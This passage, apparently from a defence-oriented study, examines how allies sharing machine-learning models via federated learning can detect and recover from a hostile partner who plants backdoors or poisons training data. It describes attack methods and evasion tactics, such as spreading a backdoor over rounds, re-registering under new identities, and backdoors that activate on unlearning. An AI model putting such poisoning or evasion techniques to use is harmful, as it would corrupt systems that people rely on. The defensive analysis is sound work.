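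DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, draws a different conclusion from the same lack of field evidence. According to its *SABER* programme page, nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risk to battlefield systems remains "largely unknown". Zhang and colleagues had tested patches outdoors by then, but on their own Jeep and with models they had trained themselves, not on a military system in use.

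SABER is meant to produce that evidence. It will build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the organisers will give the team different amounts of information about the system under test, to see how much difference access makes. This would repeat, on real equipment, the comparison in RAND's table.

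The team also has to deal with several sensors at once. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the aircraft has a colour and a thermal camera. DARPA planned to form the team from organisations that won its contracts, and welcomed both specialists in offensive cyber operations and builders of physical decoys. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that no one has yet explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

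DARPA's programme page reports no test results. Until it does, A has no published success rate for attacks on fielded systems that it could apply to its own drones, so its own trials are the best evidence it can get.

### What the approval covers

In the sixth step, A records exactly what it has approved. The record should start with the fingerprint of the model file, because any further training produces a different, untested model. It should also list the cameras, heights, seasons and vehicle types in the tests, the strength of the attacks, the detectors used for the scan and how often those detectors failed on A's own poisoned models. If A never tested the model in snow, A should note this in the record, and its officers should not use the model in snow based on the other results.

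Approval should end automatically after events such as further training, a change to a new type of camera, the discovery of intruders in D's network or the loss of a drone that carries the model. After such a loss the enemy has the weights, and A may want a spare model to switch to. Zhang and colleagues tested this by dividing the training data among three models, one for use and two as spares. Each was weaker because it was trained on less data. Under an attack by an outsider, accuracy was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. A spare is therefore worth having only if capture is likely or there are plenty of photographs to train on.

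Even a careful approval can miss a backdoor, so A also needs checks that continue while the model is in use.

### Accepting evidence from a partner whose data are secret

Official rules and guidance overlap on much of this procedure but focus on different concerns. The British defence ministry's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, governs how the ministry's own teams develop, test and use AI. In 2025, American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies issued guidance on AI data security, which recommends tracking the data's origin and using digital signatures to reveal changes. The National Academies' advice to the US Air Force is the most explicit about attacking the model during tests.

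NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, require testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life and allow certification by NATO or individual nations. They do not specify whether A must accept a certificate from D's authorities when D will not show the photographs it is based on.

A can gather some of the evidence without the photographs. It needs only the model file and its own images to verify the signature, attack the model and scan it. IARPA chose to study finished models for this reason.

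Accuracy in snow is harder to test because only D has the photographs. The partners could use TrojAI's arrangement, in which research groups sent their programs to a server that held the secret test models and got back only the scores. The photographs would stay on a computer in D's country, A would send a test program, and inspectors from both nations would watch it run. A would learn the error rate without seeing the photographs. A would still depend on D to choose typical photographs and label them correctly, but if D overstates the model's accuracy, A will probably notice within days of its first flights over snow.

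D's assurance that the model has no backdoor is much less reliable, because a disloyal D would lie and a compromised D might not know. A false assurance might also go undiscovered until the enemy uses the trigger. A should therefore never accept D's own scan in place of an independent one.

A could accept B's assessment of D's model. B has no more access to D's photographs than A has, but it can scan the same file with a different detector. TrojAI's test teams found that combining detectors from several research groups worked better than combining detectors from one group, although the gain from combining detectors was less consistent on models held back for a final check. Four nations that each scan D's model in their own way should therefore learn more than four that run the same program. They should first compare the fingerprints of their files, in case D has sent them different ones.

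## Detecting an attack in operation and removing a partner

While the system is running, the partners can check each update, each merged model and the models' answers. They also need to agree beforehand on how to remove a partner that turns out to be hostile.

### What signatures and attestation prove

Each partner signs its updates with a secret key. The signature should also cover the round number and the fingerprint of the model the partner trained from. Otherwise an enemy could record one of D's updates and resend it ten rounds later, and A would accept it as new.

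Attestation lets A check D's computer as well. A security chip in the computer signs a fingerprint of the software running there, and A compares that fingerprint with the one for the agreed training program.

The partners can also keep a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Federated Chain*, combine federated learning with a blockchain, a ledger in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If E later alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 41. But the ledger can't show whether the original entry was honest. In the design that García-Márquez and colleagues build on, several groups of participants each produce a candidate model, and the one with the highest accuracy on a public test set becomes the shared model, even if it has a backdoor.

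E can pass all these checks with its own key, the correct program and mislabelled photographs.

### Testing the merged model after every round

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) lets the participants vote on each new shared model. Each voter tests the model on its own labelled images and compares the errors, class by class, with those of earlier models. A new backdoor tends to shift the error rates for one or a few classes even on images without the trigger, because the attacker cannot tune his update to images he has never seen. If enough voters object, the server discards the model and returns to the previous one. The method works with secure aggregation because the voters need only the merged model.

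In the test on CIFAR-10, one of 100 participants tried to make the model classify cars with a striped background as birds. None of the ten participants who voted had such pictures, and five objections were enough to reject a model. When the voters compared each model with about 20 earlier ones, they caught every poisoned model and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean ones. A server testing alone wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. An attacker who tuned his update to pass the same test on his own images got past the voters at most once in nine attempts.

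The threshold for rejecting a model, meaning the number of objections required, has to allow for false votes. Suppose that *m* of *n* voters lie, and *h* honest voters misjudge the model because their images don't cover the relevant vehicles. The threshold must be higher than *m* + *h* so that these voters can't reject a good model on their own, and no higher than *n* − *m* − *h* so that the remaining voters can reject a bad one. With five partners, one liar and one mistaken voter, the threshold must be three. With two liars and one mistaken voter, no threshold works, because it would have to be above three and at most two.

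The voters also need a long enough series of earlier models. On a collection of handwritten characters, they missed every attack when they looked back over 10 models but caught every attack when they looked back over 20. An ad-hoc grouping that has just started training has no such series. The attacker in these tests planted his backdoor with a single update, and E might escape notice by spreading its backdoor over many rounds. D's first photographs of snow could again cause a false alarm.

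*CrowdGuard* (2022) describes a system in which participants examine each other's models before the server merges them, so their votes point to particular contributors, which a vote against the merged model can't do. The examination takes place inside trusted execution environments, but a hostile participant can still feed manipulated images into its own environment. The server therefore groups similar votes to limit the influence of false ones.

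### Following one partner over many rounds

Some merging rules, such as Krum, evaluate each round's updates without using what a partner sent in earlier rounds. Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, tested SafeguardSGD, which adds up each participant's updates over windows of 10 and 30 rounds. It measures how far each total has drifted from the others and permanently removes any participant whose drift exceeds a threshold.

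Small deviations add up if they point the same way, but largely cancel out if they are random. In a simplified version with the paper's threshold of 0.75, a partner that deviates by 0.05 in the same direction every round crosses the threshold after 15 rounds. If it deviates by only 0.02, its total over 30 rounds is 0.6 and it is not removed.

In the experiment, five participants, one of them hostile, trained a model to detect fires in pictures of building interiors. Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on pictures with fire and its accuracy on pictures without fire.

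| What the attacker sent | Average round of removal | Accuracy with SafeguardSGD | Accuracy with Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0 | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| Its update, enlarged | 2.0 | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Its update, reversed | 3.0 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Its update, reversed and reduced to a tenth | 6.3 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Its update, reduced to half | 16.7 | 95.5% | 95.4% |

Krum never removes anyone, and in the case in the last row it still chose the attacker's update in about 35% of rounds. The history made it possible to identify that attacker, but using it barely improved the model, since Krum was more accurate against four of the five attacks. Attackers who reduced their updates by a fifth or less were never caught, but they did no measurable harm.

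The last attack is also hard to tell from honest behaviour, because the attacker's update points in the right direction but is too short. A partner that trains less because its batteries are low might send much the same update. Argyrou and colleagues did not test a backdoor, colluding attackers or an attacker who changes tactics.

Their system also has no permanent host. Each round, a different participant merges the updates, then passes the model and everyone's history to the next. A participant qualifies if the rule has never flagged it and it took part in at least four of the last five rounds, including all of the last three. Removing an attacker took about as many rounds as with a fixed server, or fewer. An attacker can still get the role before the rule flags it, which happened once in the tests without measurable damage. A cleverer attacker could falsify the histories before passing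 them on, so every partner has good reason to keep its own copy of the ledger.

### Members who leave and come back

A history is useful only if it stays attached to the right partner. If SafeguardSGD removes E after about 16 rounds, E can register a new unit with a clean record and stay for about another 16. Six identities used in turn would cover a 100-round training run. In an ad-hoc grouping, honest units may also leave before anyone has learned much about them.

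*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points to methods from other distributed systems that expose false identities by their internet addresses, network behaviour and social connections. These clues are weaker in the field, where units move, change radios and share satellite links. The partners could instead attach the history to the nation that vouches for a unit, so that E's new unit inherits E's record, but one captured tablet could then spoil the record of a whole army.

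Permanent removal suits an attacker that stays hostile, as Argyrou and colleagues assume. If intruders controlled D for a week and D has since replaced its computers, its old record reflects what the intruders did. D needs a way to rejoin, with new keys and little influence at first. The other partners must decide whether to readmit it themselves, because the rule cannot distinguish D's case from E's.

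### When models disagree

A can also monitor the shared model's answers. Suppose A's drones run its own classifier alongside the shared one, and the two disagreed on 3% of images during testing. A should then expect about 30 disagreements in 1,000 new images, give or take 10, and 60 would be a warning. A few marked tanks would barely change the total, so an officer should also look at every image that A's own model labels "tank" and the shared model labels "bus".

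Agreement between machines is limited evidence that they are right. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs, and several versions failed together more often than chance would predict. *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, cites this result as a warning against treating agreement as proof.

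The article is mainly about the opposite problem, in which allies run the same model on the same input and get different results without any attack. Its main evidence is an experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company gave a large language model the same request 1,000 times, always selecting the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

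The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. When Thinking Machines kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers matched, but in a separate speed test the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

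This experiment varied the load on the server, not the hardware. Thinking Machines mention only in passing that a different graphics processor or software version may also change the result. Rounding should change the class the vehicle classifier picks only when two classes are nearly tied.

Timing may be more dangerous. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which two systems must each wait for a local check before recommending the release of a sensor track. One is overloaded or has slowed down to avoid overheating, so its check arrives after the deadline and the software takes its fallback path. The article proposes that allies test for this by replaying the same mission inputs on all their hardware while varying load, power, temperature limits and response times, first one at a time and then together. The test allows answers to differ in wording, but no system may gain a permission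 because a check came too late.

When A and C get different answers for the same photograph, they should first compare the fingerprints of their models. If these differ, one of them has an old or altered file. If they match, A and C can rerun the photograph with the same settings on their own computers and on a third. If the two answers have nearly equal scores, rounding probably caused the disagreement. If one computer's result still differs greatly from the other two, its software has probably been altered or misconfigured. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor in the shared model, because every copy would give the same wrong answer.

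### Why expelling E is not enough

As soon as the other partners suspect E, they are justified in ignoring its updates and answers while they investigate, because they can reverse that step. If they then expel E, they revoke its keys and logins, stop sending it new weights, and change any merging rules and agent instructions that it knows. Expelling E doesn't take away its old copy of the model or remove whatever it trained into the others' copies.

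*Neurotoxin* (2022) explains why backdoors fade as the others keep training: honest updates gradually overwrite the weights on which the backdoor depends. The speed varies greatly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that even a fairly poor backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds after a single hostile update. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) compares how often two kinds of backdoor still worked 120 rounds after the attack:

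| Images | More durable backdoor | Less durable backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Traffic signs | 57.8% | 1.0% |

In an experiment without defences, reported in *SPA* (2025), a backdoor kept working more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds after the attackers had stopped. Partners who train for only 100 rounds in total therefore can't wait for a backdoor to disappear. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of persistence among the attacker's goals.

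### Going back or starting again

Returning to an earlier model is quick if the partners have stored one, but Cao and colleagues point out that the server does not know in which round the attack began. Only versions from before E joined are certain to be free of its influence. If E was there from the start, the only such version is the untrained network. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes going back to a later model that the attackers had not yet affected significantly. It is difficult to judge whether a backdoor has significantly affected a model when its trigger is unknown.

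The safest choice is to train a new model without E. *FedRecover* reduces the work this takes. The server stores all models and updates from the original training and uses them to estimate most of the updates the remaining participants would send. The participants compute real updates only in the first and last rounds, at intervals in between, and when an estimate is suspiciously large. In a test on handwritten digits with 40 hostile participants, this lowered attack success from 100% to 1%, as full retraining did, and saved the participants 88% of the work on average.

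With five partners and a 6.7-megabyte model, the history of 100 rounds takes up about 4 gigabytes, which is easy to store. The partners may still object, because A would keep every individual update and could study them for traces of the others' data. With secure aggregation, A would have no individual updates to store.

### Unlearning a contribution

Federated unlearning tries to remove one participant's influence without training again. One approach estimates how the weights would have differed without E. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, give the correction as approximately

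θ′ − θ ≈ *H*⁻¹ · *g*

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after, *g* is the sum of the gradients for E's data divided by the amount of remaining data, and *H* describes how sharply the loss on the remaining data curves.

Suppose the best values of one weight for the data of partners A to D are 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40, and the best value for E's data is 1.00. If each partner's loss is half the squared distance from its best value, joint training sets the weight to the average, 0.40. The gradient of E's loss there is 0.40 − 1.00 = −0.60. Dividing this by the number of remaining partners, four, gives −0.15, and dividing by the curvature, which is 1, leaves it unchanged. Adding the result to 0.40 gives a corrected weight of 0.25, which is exactly the average of the best values for A to D.

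The calculation is exact only because this loss is a simple parabola. A neural network's loss is not, and a backdoor can be a large change. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, tested a fast version on CIFAR-10 after one of ten participants had planted a backdoor:

| Model | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the backdoor | 84.4% | 72.7% | – |
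| After unlearning | 71.4% | 72.6% | 4 seconds |
| After full retraining | 9.6% | 72.6% | 31 minutes |

They suggest unlearning as a first line of defence until retraining is finished, but a trigger that still works 71% of the time leaves an officer who uses the model to find tanks with little protection. Other methods do better. In tests reported in *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026), the response to the trigger fell almost to the level of a retrained model. The researchers had planted that trigger themselves to trace one participant's contribution, so they knew what to measure.

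A hostile partner can't be trusted to help remove its own contribution, a problem that privacy research can ignore. Mahdavi and colleagues, and Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) in *FedCARE*, have the departing participant calculate the correction from its own data, which E has no reason to do honestly. A method called NoT, which reverses the sign of some weights, needs neither E's data nor stored updates, according to *FedUP* (2025). But Li, Chu and colleagues criticise NoT for disrupting what the model has learned so severely that the model needs extensive further training. They also warn that training after unlearning can bring the removed contribution back.

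Unlearning can trigger an attack. *BadFU* (2025) describes backdoors that stay inactive until the server unlearns certain data. In one test, attack success rose from 15% to 86% after the unlearning. The partners should therefore treat a model that has unlearned E's contribution as new and untested.

### Seventy-two hours out of contact

Suppose the partners expel E at noon on Monday, while two of C's drone teams and one of D's are out of radio contact until noon on Thursday. Until then, these teams keep running the old model, which may contain E's backdoor, and keep accepting messages signed by E. The enemy may also know which model they are using.

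The partners can limit this only by preparing for it. If each unit's list of valid keys expires after 24 hours, the isolated teams stop trusting E by noon on Tuesday at the latest, but they also stop trusting A and B and have to work alone for two days. A brief radio window would help, because a signed 200-byte order to drop E and change models takes under two seconds to send at 1,000 bits per second. A 6.7-megabyte model would take about 15 hours at that rate, so the replacement has to be on the drone already.

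The fallback must be a model to which E never contributed, such as one that C trained alone, and the teams must have tested it on their own drones. The system must be able to switch to it without a link, either when the key list expires or when the officer on the spot orders it, and the screen should show which model is running. The fallback may only reduce what the system is allowed to do. For example, "bus" could become an unconfirmed answer that an officer has to check, but a missing message from headquarters must never let the software act on its own.

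The spare model will probably be less accurate. If it is right on 80% of images instead of 90%, and a team collects 500 images an hour, switching for the last 48 hours causes about 2,400 more errors. Most long silences have nothing to do with an expelled partner, so these extra errors would usually bring no benefit. Where a drone can run both models, it is better to keep using the shared one and have the spare check every image that the shared model labels "bus".

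When contact returns on Thursday, the order of events matters:

1. The teams load the new key list before they accept anything else.
2. They replace the old model, if a clean one is ready.
3. A rejects any updates that they trained from the old model, which could carry the backdoor into the new one. A can recognise these by the starting fingerprint in the signature. The teams can train again from the clean model on the same photographs.
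4. They run the clean model on the images from the past three days. Officers look at each vehicle that has changed from "bus" to "tank" and correct any reports based on the old answer.

The clean model may not be ready by then. On the small computers used to test DFL-C, one round of training took one to four hours, so 100 rounds would take between 4 and 17 days. Units that never lost contact also need the fallback during that time.

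## Deciding whether shared learning is worth the risk

After removing a hostile partner, the others may need days or weeks to retrain. Before they start sharing, partners should therefore estimate what they would gain and how much a hidden attack would harm them.

### When more data are worth having

Verma and colleagues give a simple rule for the gain. *Q* is the amount of training data, and ν is the noise rate, the share of items that are wrong, such as a photograph of a truck labelled "tank". *Q*(1 − ν) is therefore the number of correct items. With *o* for the old data and *n* for the combined set after sharing, a partner is better off sharing if

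*Q*ₙ(1 − νₙ) > *Q*ₒ(1 − νₒ)

Suppose the five drone partners' 10,000 photographs have a noise rate of 5%, so 9,500 are correctly labelled. A sixth nation offers 15,000 more, but 30% of its labels are wrong. The combined set would have 25,000 photographs with a noise rate of 20%. By this rule the group should accept the offer, because 20,000 photographs would be correctly labelled, up from 9,500.

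The rule comes from an older result that treats learning like collecting a set of picture cards. Each correct example may fill a gap in the collection, and gaps become rarer as it grows. This leads to an approximation for a model's precision, the share of its "tank" answers that are right:

*p* = 1 − *C*₀ · e^(−2*Q*(1 − ν))

*C*₀ is a constant that depends on the task. The only property of the data in the formula is the number of correct items, so adding correct items always helps. But the formula can't predict how much it helps, because with thousands of photographs the exponential term is practically zero both before and after sharing.

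Under this rule, wrong labels never count against an offer. If 90% of the sixth nation's labels were wrong, it would still bring 1,500 correctly labeled photographs. That would raise the group's total of these from 9,500 to 11,000, so the offer would pass, even though 56% of the labels in the combined training set would be false. Verma and colleagues therefore limit the rule to small noise rates, and even the 20% in the first example is arguably too high. They also point out that duplicates add nothing, so if the sixth nation's correctly labeled photographs only repeat what the group already has, the group would gain only mislabeled photographs.

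The gain differs from partner to partner. At a noise rate of 5% throughout, joining the original group of five increases A's supply of correct photographs two and a half times, from 3,800 to 9,500, and E's twentyfold, from 475 to 9,500. Without E, the other four would still have 9,025 correct photographs, so if they have doubts about E, they would lose little by leaving it out unless E has photographed something that nobody else has.

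### What fifty photographs can do

Now suppose all six nations share, and E replaces 50 of its correct photographs with photographs of marked tanks labelled "bus". The noise rate rises from 20% to 20.2%, and the number of correct photographs falls from 20,000 to 19,950. The rule still favours sharing by almost the same margin.

Fifty planted photographs may nevertheless be enough for a backdoor, because they all push the model the same way. Ordinary mistakes partly cancel out, since some trucks are labelled "tank" and some tanks "truck". In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker had at most 27 pictures with the trigger, but he also enlarged his update, which a partner that only hands over photographs cannot do.

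The partners have to account for the risk of an attack themselves, and they can do so by expressing its harm as a number of ordinary errors. Suppose the drones take 1,000 photographs a day for 100 days, and sharing raises accuracy from 85% to 90%, which avoids 5,000 errors. Suppose officers also judge that missing one enemy column because of a planted trigger would be as harmful as 100,000 ordinary errors. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the probability of such an attack during those 100 days is below 5%. No published experiment gives this probability for a real coalition, so the officers have to estimate it from what they know about their partners.

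### Measuring quality and value

Verma and colleagues also define two measures for judging an offer of data. Quality of information is the distance Δ between a data set *I* and the ground truth *G*, meaning what was really there:

QoI(*I*) = Δ(*I*, *G*)

If the distance is the number of wrong labels, a set with four wrong labels has a quality of 4 and a perfect set has a quality of 0, so lower is better. But the sample acceptance rule in the same paper requires the quality to be above a threshold, which makes sense only if higher is better. A programmer who used the distance directly in that rule would accept the sets with the most wrong labels and reject those with the fewest.

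Value of information measures how far new data *J* change the decisions *a* that a partner reaches with the data *I* it already has:

VoI(*J* | *I*) = δ(*a*(*J* + *I*), *a*(*I*))

where δ is the distance between two decisions. Suppose A's classifier labels 1,000 test photographs, A retrains it with D's data added, and 60 answers change. If δ counts changed answers, D's data have a value of 60 for A. They might have no value for a partner with plenty of its own snow photographs. If B and C offer the same pictures, those that arrive second are worth nothing.

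The measure does not distinguish improvement from damage. Data from E that made the model label 60 photographs of tanks as buses instead of tanks would also have a value of 60, so somebody at A has to check which answers changed. A backdoor changes no answers on photographs without the trigger, so this check would not reveal it either.

Nobody has the full ground truth, so the data curator has to estimate quality from other signs, such as whether the offered data agree with data already accepted, whether all classes are well represented, and how many independent examples the set contains. If the first delivery contains systematic errors, the curator will still judge every later delivery against it.

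### Sharing nothing, answers, weights or data

The table compares the options for the drone partners, using photographs of 5 megabytes each and the 6.7-megabyte model.

| What they share | Gain | Exposure to manipulation | Leakage of training data | Traffic | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None; E has only its 500 photographs | Outsiders and intruders | None, unless a model is captured | None | Nothing to undo |
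| Answers | Partners correct each other's errors, but no model improves | False answers | Little | A few bytes per answer, or 20 megabytes if A sends one photograph to the other four | Immediate |
| Weights | One model that has learned from all 10,000 photographs | Planted triggers, and every partner can study the model | Some | 1.3 gigabytes per partner for 100 rounds | Hard: the leaver keeps a copy, and its influence stays in the model |
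| Data | The same, and the trainer can correct the labels | Mislabelled photographs, and a dishonest trainer | Complete | 2.5 gigabytes from E, 20 from A | The others can retrain without the leaver's photographs but may keep them |

Pooling answers can reveal more than the answers themselves. If A wants B to classify a photograph, B has to see it, and can learn from it where A's drone was and how sharp its camera is. The partners avoid this only when each classifies its own photograph of the vehicle.

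Sharing data exposes the partners to less manipulation than sharing weights. Someone checking the pooled photographs can spot a marked tank labelled "bus", and E has no update to enlarge or disguise. If E leaves, the trainer can delete E's photographs and retrain without help from the other partners.

Partners who distrust one another have the most need to inspect each other's photographs but are also the least willing to share them. They can pool photographs of ordinary vehicles, which reveal little, and keep the sensitive ones out of the joint training.

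### What weights reveal about the data

Weights can give away some of the photographs. Take one unit of the network's first layer, which multiplies each pixel value *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and adds one further adjustable number, the bias *b*:

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*

Let *g* stand for how fast the loss changes with *z*. For a single photograph *x*, the gradient is *g* · *x* for the weights and *g* for the bias. Anyone who sees both can recover the photograph by dividing the first by the second.

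If the two pixel values are 0.2 and 0.7 and *g* = −0.5, the gradient is (−0.10, −0.35) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.2, 0.7), the exact pixel values.

Real updates are much harder to reverse. When a partner trains on many photographs before sending an update, the gradients from those photographs add up, and the division returns only a mixture of them. The leak is therefore worst for a partner that trains on very few photographs between exchanges. Unless the partners use secure aggregation, A, as host, sees each update separately and can compare it with the model it sent out.

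The finished model can leak training data as well. A language model trained several times on a rare document may reproduce parts of it, and every partner can query its own copy for as long as it likes. Larger batches and added noise reduce the leakage, but noise also lowers accuracy.

### Three laboratories, one language model

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, have used federated learning to build a joint language model. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), the three signed one memorandum covering data management and the transfer of weights. The agency that funds them wants to eventually train and retrain models on classified data. Researchers are still working to ensure that the model does not memorise or reproduce the laboratories' data.

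Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, describes tests on about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers, split three ways. Training ran for eight rounds:

| Model size | All data at one site | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion weights | 45 hours | 28 hours |

The federated runs were faster than the single-site runs because three sites worked at once, but they still took well over a third of the time. Some of that time may have been spent waiting, since the figures can include hours in a computer's queue. A federated run with 70 billion weights was still unfinished in August 2026. According to Carlson, one cause of failed runs is that the server and all sites must stay constantly synchronised. These results show that the method is practical, but the argument for using it is that it produces a better model, which can't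 be judged from training times.

The laboratories use shared learning because they cannot easily share their text, not to save bandwidth. One copy of the largest model is about 130 gigabytes, so sending it to a laboratory and back for eight rounds would take about 2,080 gigabytes of traffic before any compression. Sandia's first set of its own data has about 150 million tokens, or about 0.6 gigabytes of text at four characters per token. Sending the text instead would cause roughly 3,500 times less traffic.

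Plain averaging gives the three laboratories no protection against a hostile member, and Krum would need at least five participants to provide any. The arrangement therefore depends on the laboratories' own security. That is reasonable for institutions of one government working under one programme, but five armed forces could not simply copy the arrangement.

### Swapping models in flight

AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, held its first AI trial in England in April 2023. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) reports that more than 70 people took part. British and Australian drones searched for vehicles including a Challenger 2 tank and a former Eastern Bloc armoured vehicle. The teams developed joint models, tested them and ran them on each other's drones. They retrained the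 models to recognise new targets and shared the new versions with their partners. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) lists retraining the models in flight as one of several world firsts.

The three nations exchanged finished models, which is not federated learning as either ministry describes it. The British account says that they also share the data behind the models, so they can check one another's labels, which five partners who exchange only weights cannot do.

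Retraining in flight is harder to make safe, because nobody can scan the new model for backdoors while the drone is in the air. The partners could at least keep the previous version on board and run a short automatic test on stored photographs before switching to the new one. The test would catch a botched update but not a hidden trigger.

In a later AUKUS trial, the UK Government reports, a joint team again retrained models and put them on several nations' drones. Another, in Australia, looked for weaknesses in robotic vehicles and their sensors, which the UK Government says was meant to help partners understand and reduce threats to them. The UK Government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023) describes a simpler arrangement, in which American maritime patrol aircraft ran British algorithms. Because only one nation supplies the model in such an arrangement, the user knows whose work to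 examine.

### Bringing the models to the data

Ukraine keeps its data at home and lets others train models there. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million labelled battlefield frames, most of them from DELTA, the army's battle management system. Companies are not eligible if they are under sanctions or if their owners or managers have ties to Russia. The ministry says that a detection system trained on these frames finds 70% of enemy targets in real time.

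A government resolution also opened the platform to foreign partners. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners* explains that these partners train models without direct access to sensitive databases. Britain became the first foreign government to join, under an agreement it signed with Ukraine on 24 August 2026. In return, Ukraine gets support from British universities, researchers and companies, according to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

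A month later, Britain invited up to a dozen companies to apply. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine anonymises the data, delays their release, and does not let companies download them. The companies must also pass Ukrainian export controls, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). They pay nothing for the data but must license any software they develop with them to the Ukrainian army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which cites the New York Times.

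The data sit in one place and nobody merges the companies' models, so this is not federated learning either. Keeping the models separate is a safeguard, because a hostile company that cannot change the shared data should be able to spoil only its own model. Ukraine knows exactly which photographs that model was trained on and can test it before the army uses it.

Two risks remain. A trained model may carry traces of the photographs out of the secure area, though the delay makes them less useful to an enemy. The second risk is that every company learns from the same collection. If Russia staged decoys that Ukrainian staff labelled as real tanks, or if intruders changed labels on the platform, the error could appear in products from dozens of companies. If a British officer compared three of these products and they agreed, that would be little evidence that they were right.

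Among the drone partners, D could offer its snow photographs this way. A would send its classifier to D's computer, train it there and then retrieve it. A would still have to trust D's labels, and D's staff could copy A's classifier while it was there.

### A common picture of the eastern flank

NATO members are connecting their sensors, weapons and command posts along the alliance's eastern flank. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*, which relays a report by Breaking Defense, describes a planned common data layer in which each country keeps ownership and control of the data it supplies. Developers from 12 countries met in Wiesbaden to extend the network. In a four-day experiment in Romania, American and allied personnel combined data from three manufacturers' radars into a single air picture without modifying the radars.

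Nobody has described any joint training in this network, so it is data sharing and not federated learning. The word "federated" can mislead here because the Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* uses the phrase "federated political reality" to mean that each NATO ally keeps control of its own data.

The network is mainly vulnerable to false reports, such as one of the three radars showing an aircraft that isn't there. A country can leave quickly by no longer sending data, but the others then can't see whatever only that country could see.

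Of these projects, only the laboratories' model fits the definition of federated learning, and it does not cross a border.

### The case for federated learning across borders

RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia* (2026), a commentary by the analyst Vanessa Geidel, argues for federated learning, which would let several countries train one model without sending raw data abroad. Disinformation, cyber attacks and threats to shipping cross borders, but Australia's technical projects with other countries are mostly bilateral. Countries such as Japan, South Korea and Singapore already have the skills and computers to take part. Geidel adds that Pacific island states without the infrastructure to join would still benefit from a model suited to their region.

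Her evidence comes from civilian work. A system at Fubon, a Taiwanese financial group, detected 80% of fraud attempts and kept NT$360 million from criminals. This shows that the method can produce a useful detector, but not how well the detector would work if a participant tried to make it fail.

The commentary says that federated learning preserves "data sovereignty", which is true in the narrow sense that each partner keeps its own files. It does not discuss what the weights reveal or what a hostile participant could plant. It also expects federated learning to need less communication than related methods of distributed training. Compared with sending the data, however, federated learning needs more communication for large language models, according to the laboratories' figures.

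Delay is harmful in Geidel's examples because fraudsters and propagandists change their methods constantly, and a country that learns only from its own cases discovers new methods late. However, a false story that got past the joint model would get past it in every participating country, including island states that did not help build the model and could not check it. Her advice to begin with low-risk projects is therefore the strongest part of her argument. If a joint fraud detector fails, banks lose money but can switch it off. Such projects also let countries learn how their partners behave before relying on them in combat.

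### Old vulnerabilities with larger consequences

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but changes the damage an attack can do once commanders depend on it to see and decide. Adversaries can steal weights, poison training data, deceive sensors, cut links or destroy hardware. People remain the weakest element because attackers can trick them and because they lose the skills they hand over to machines.

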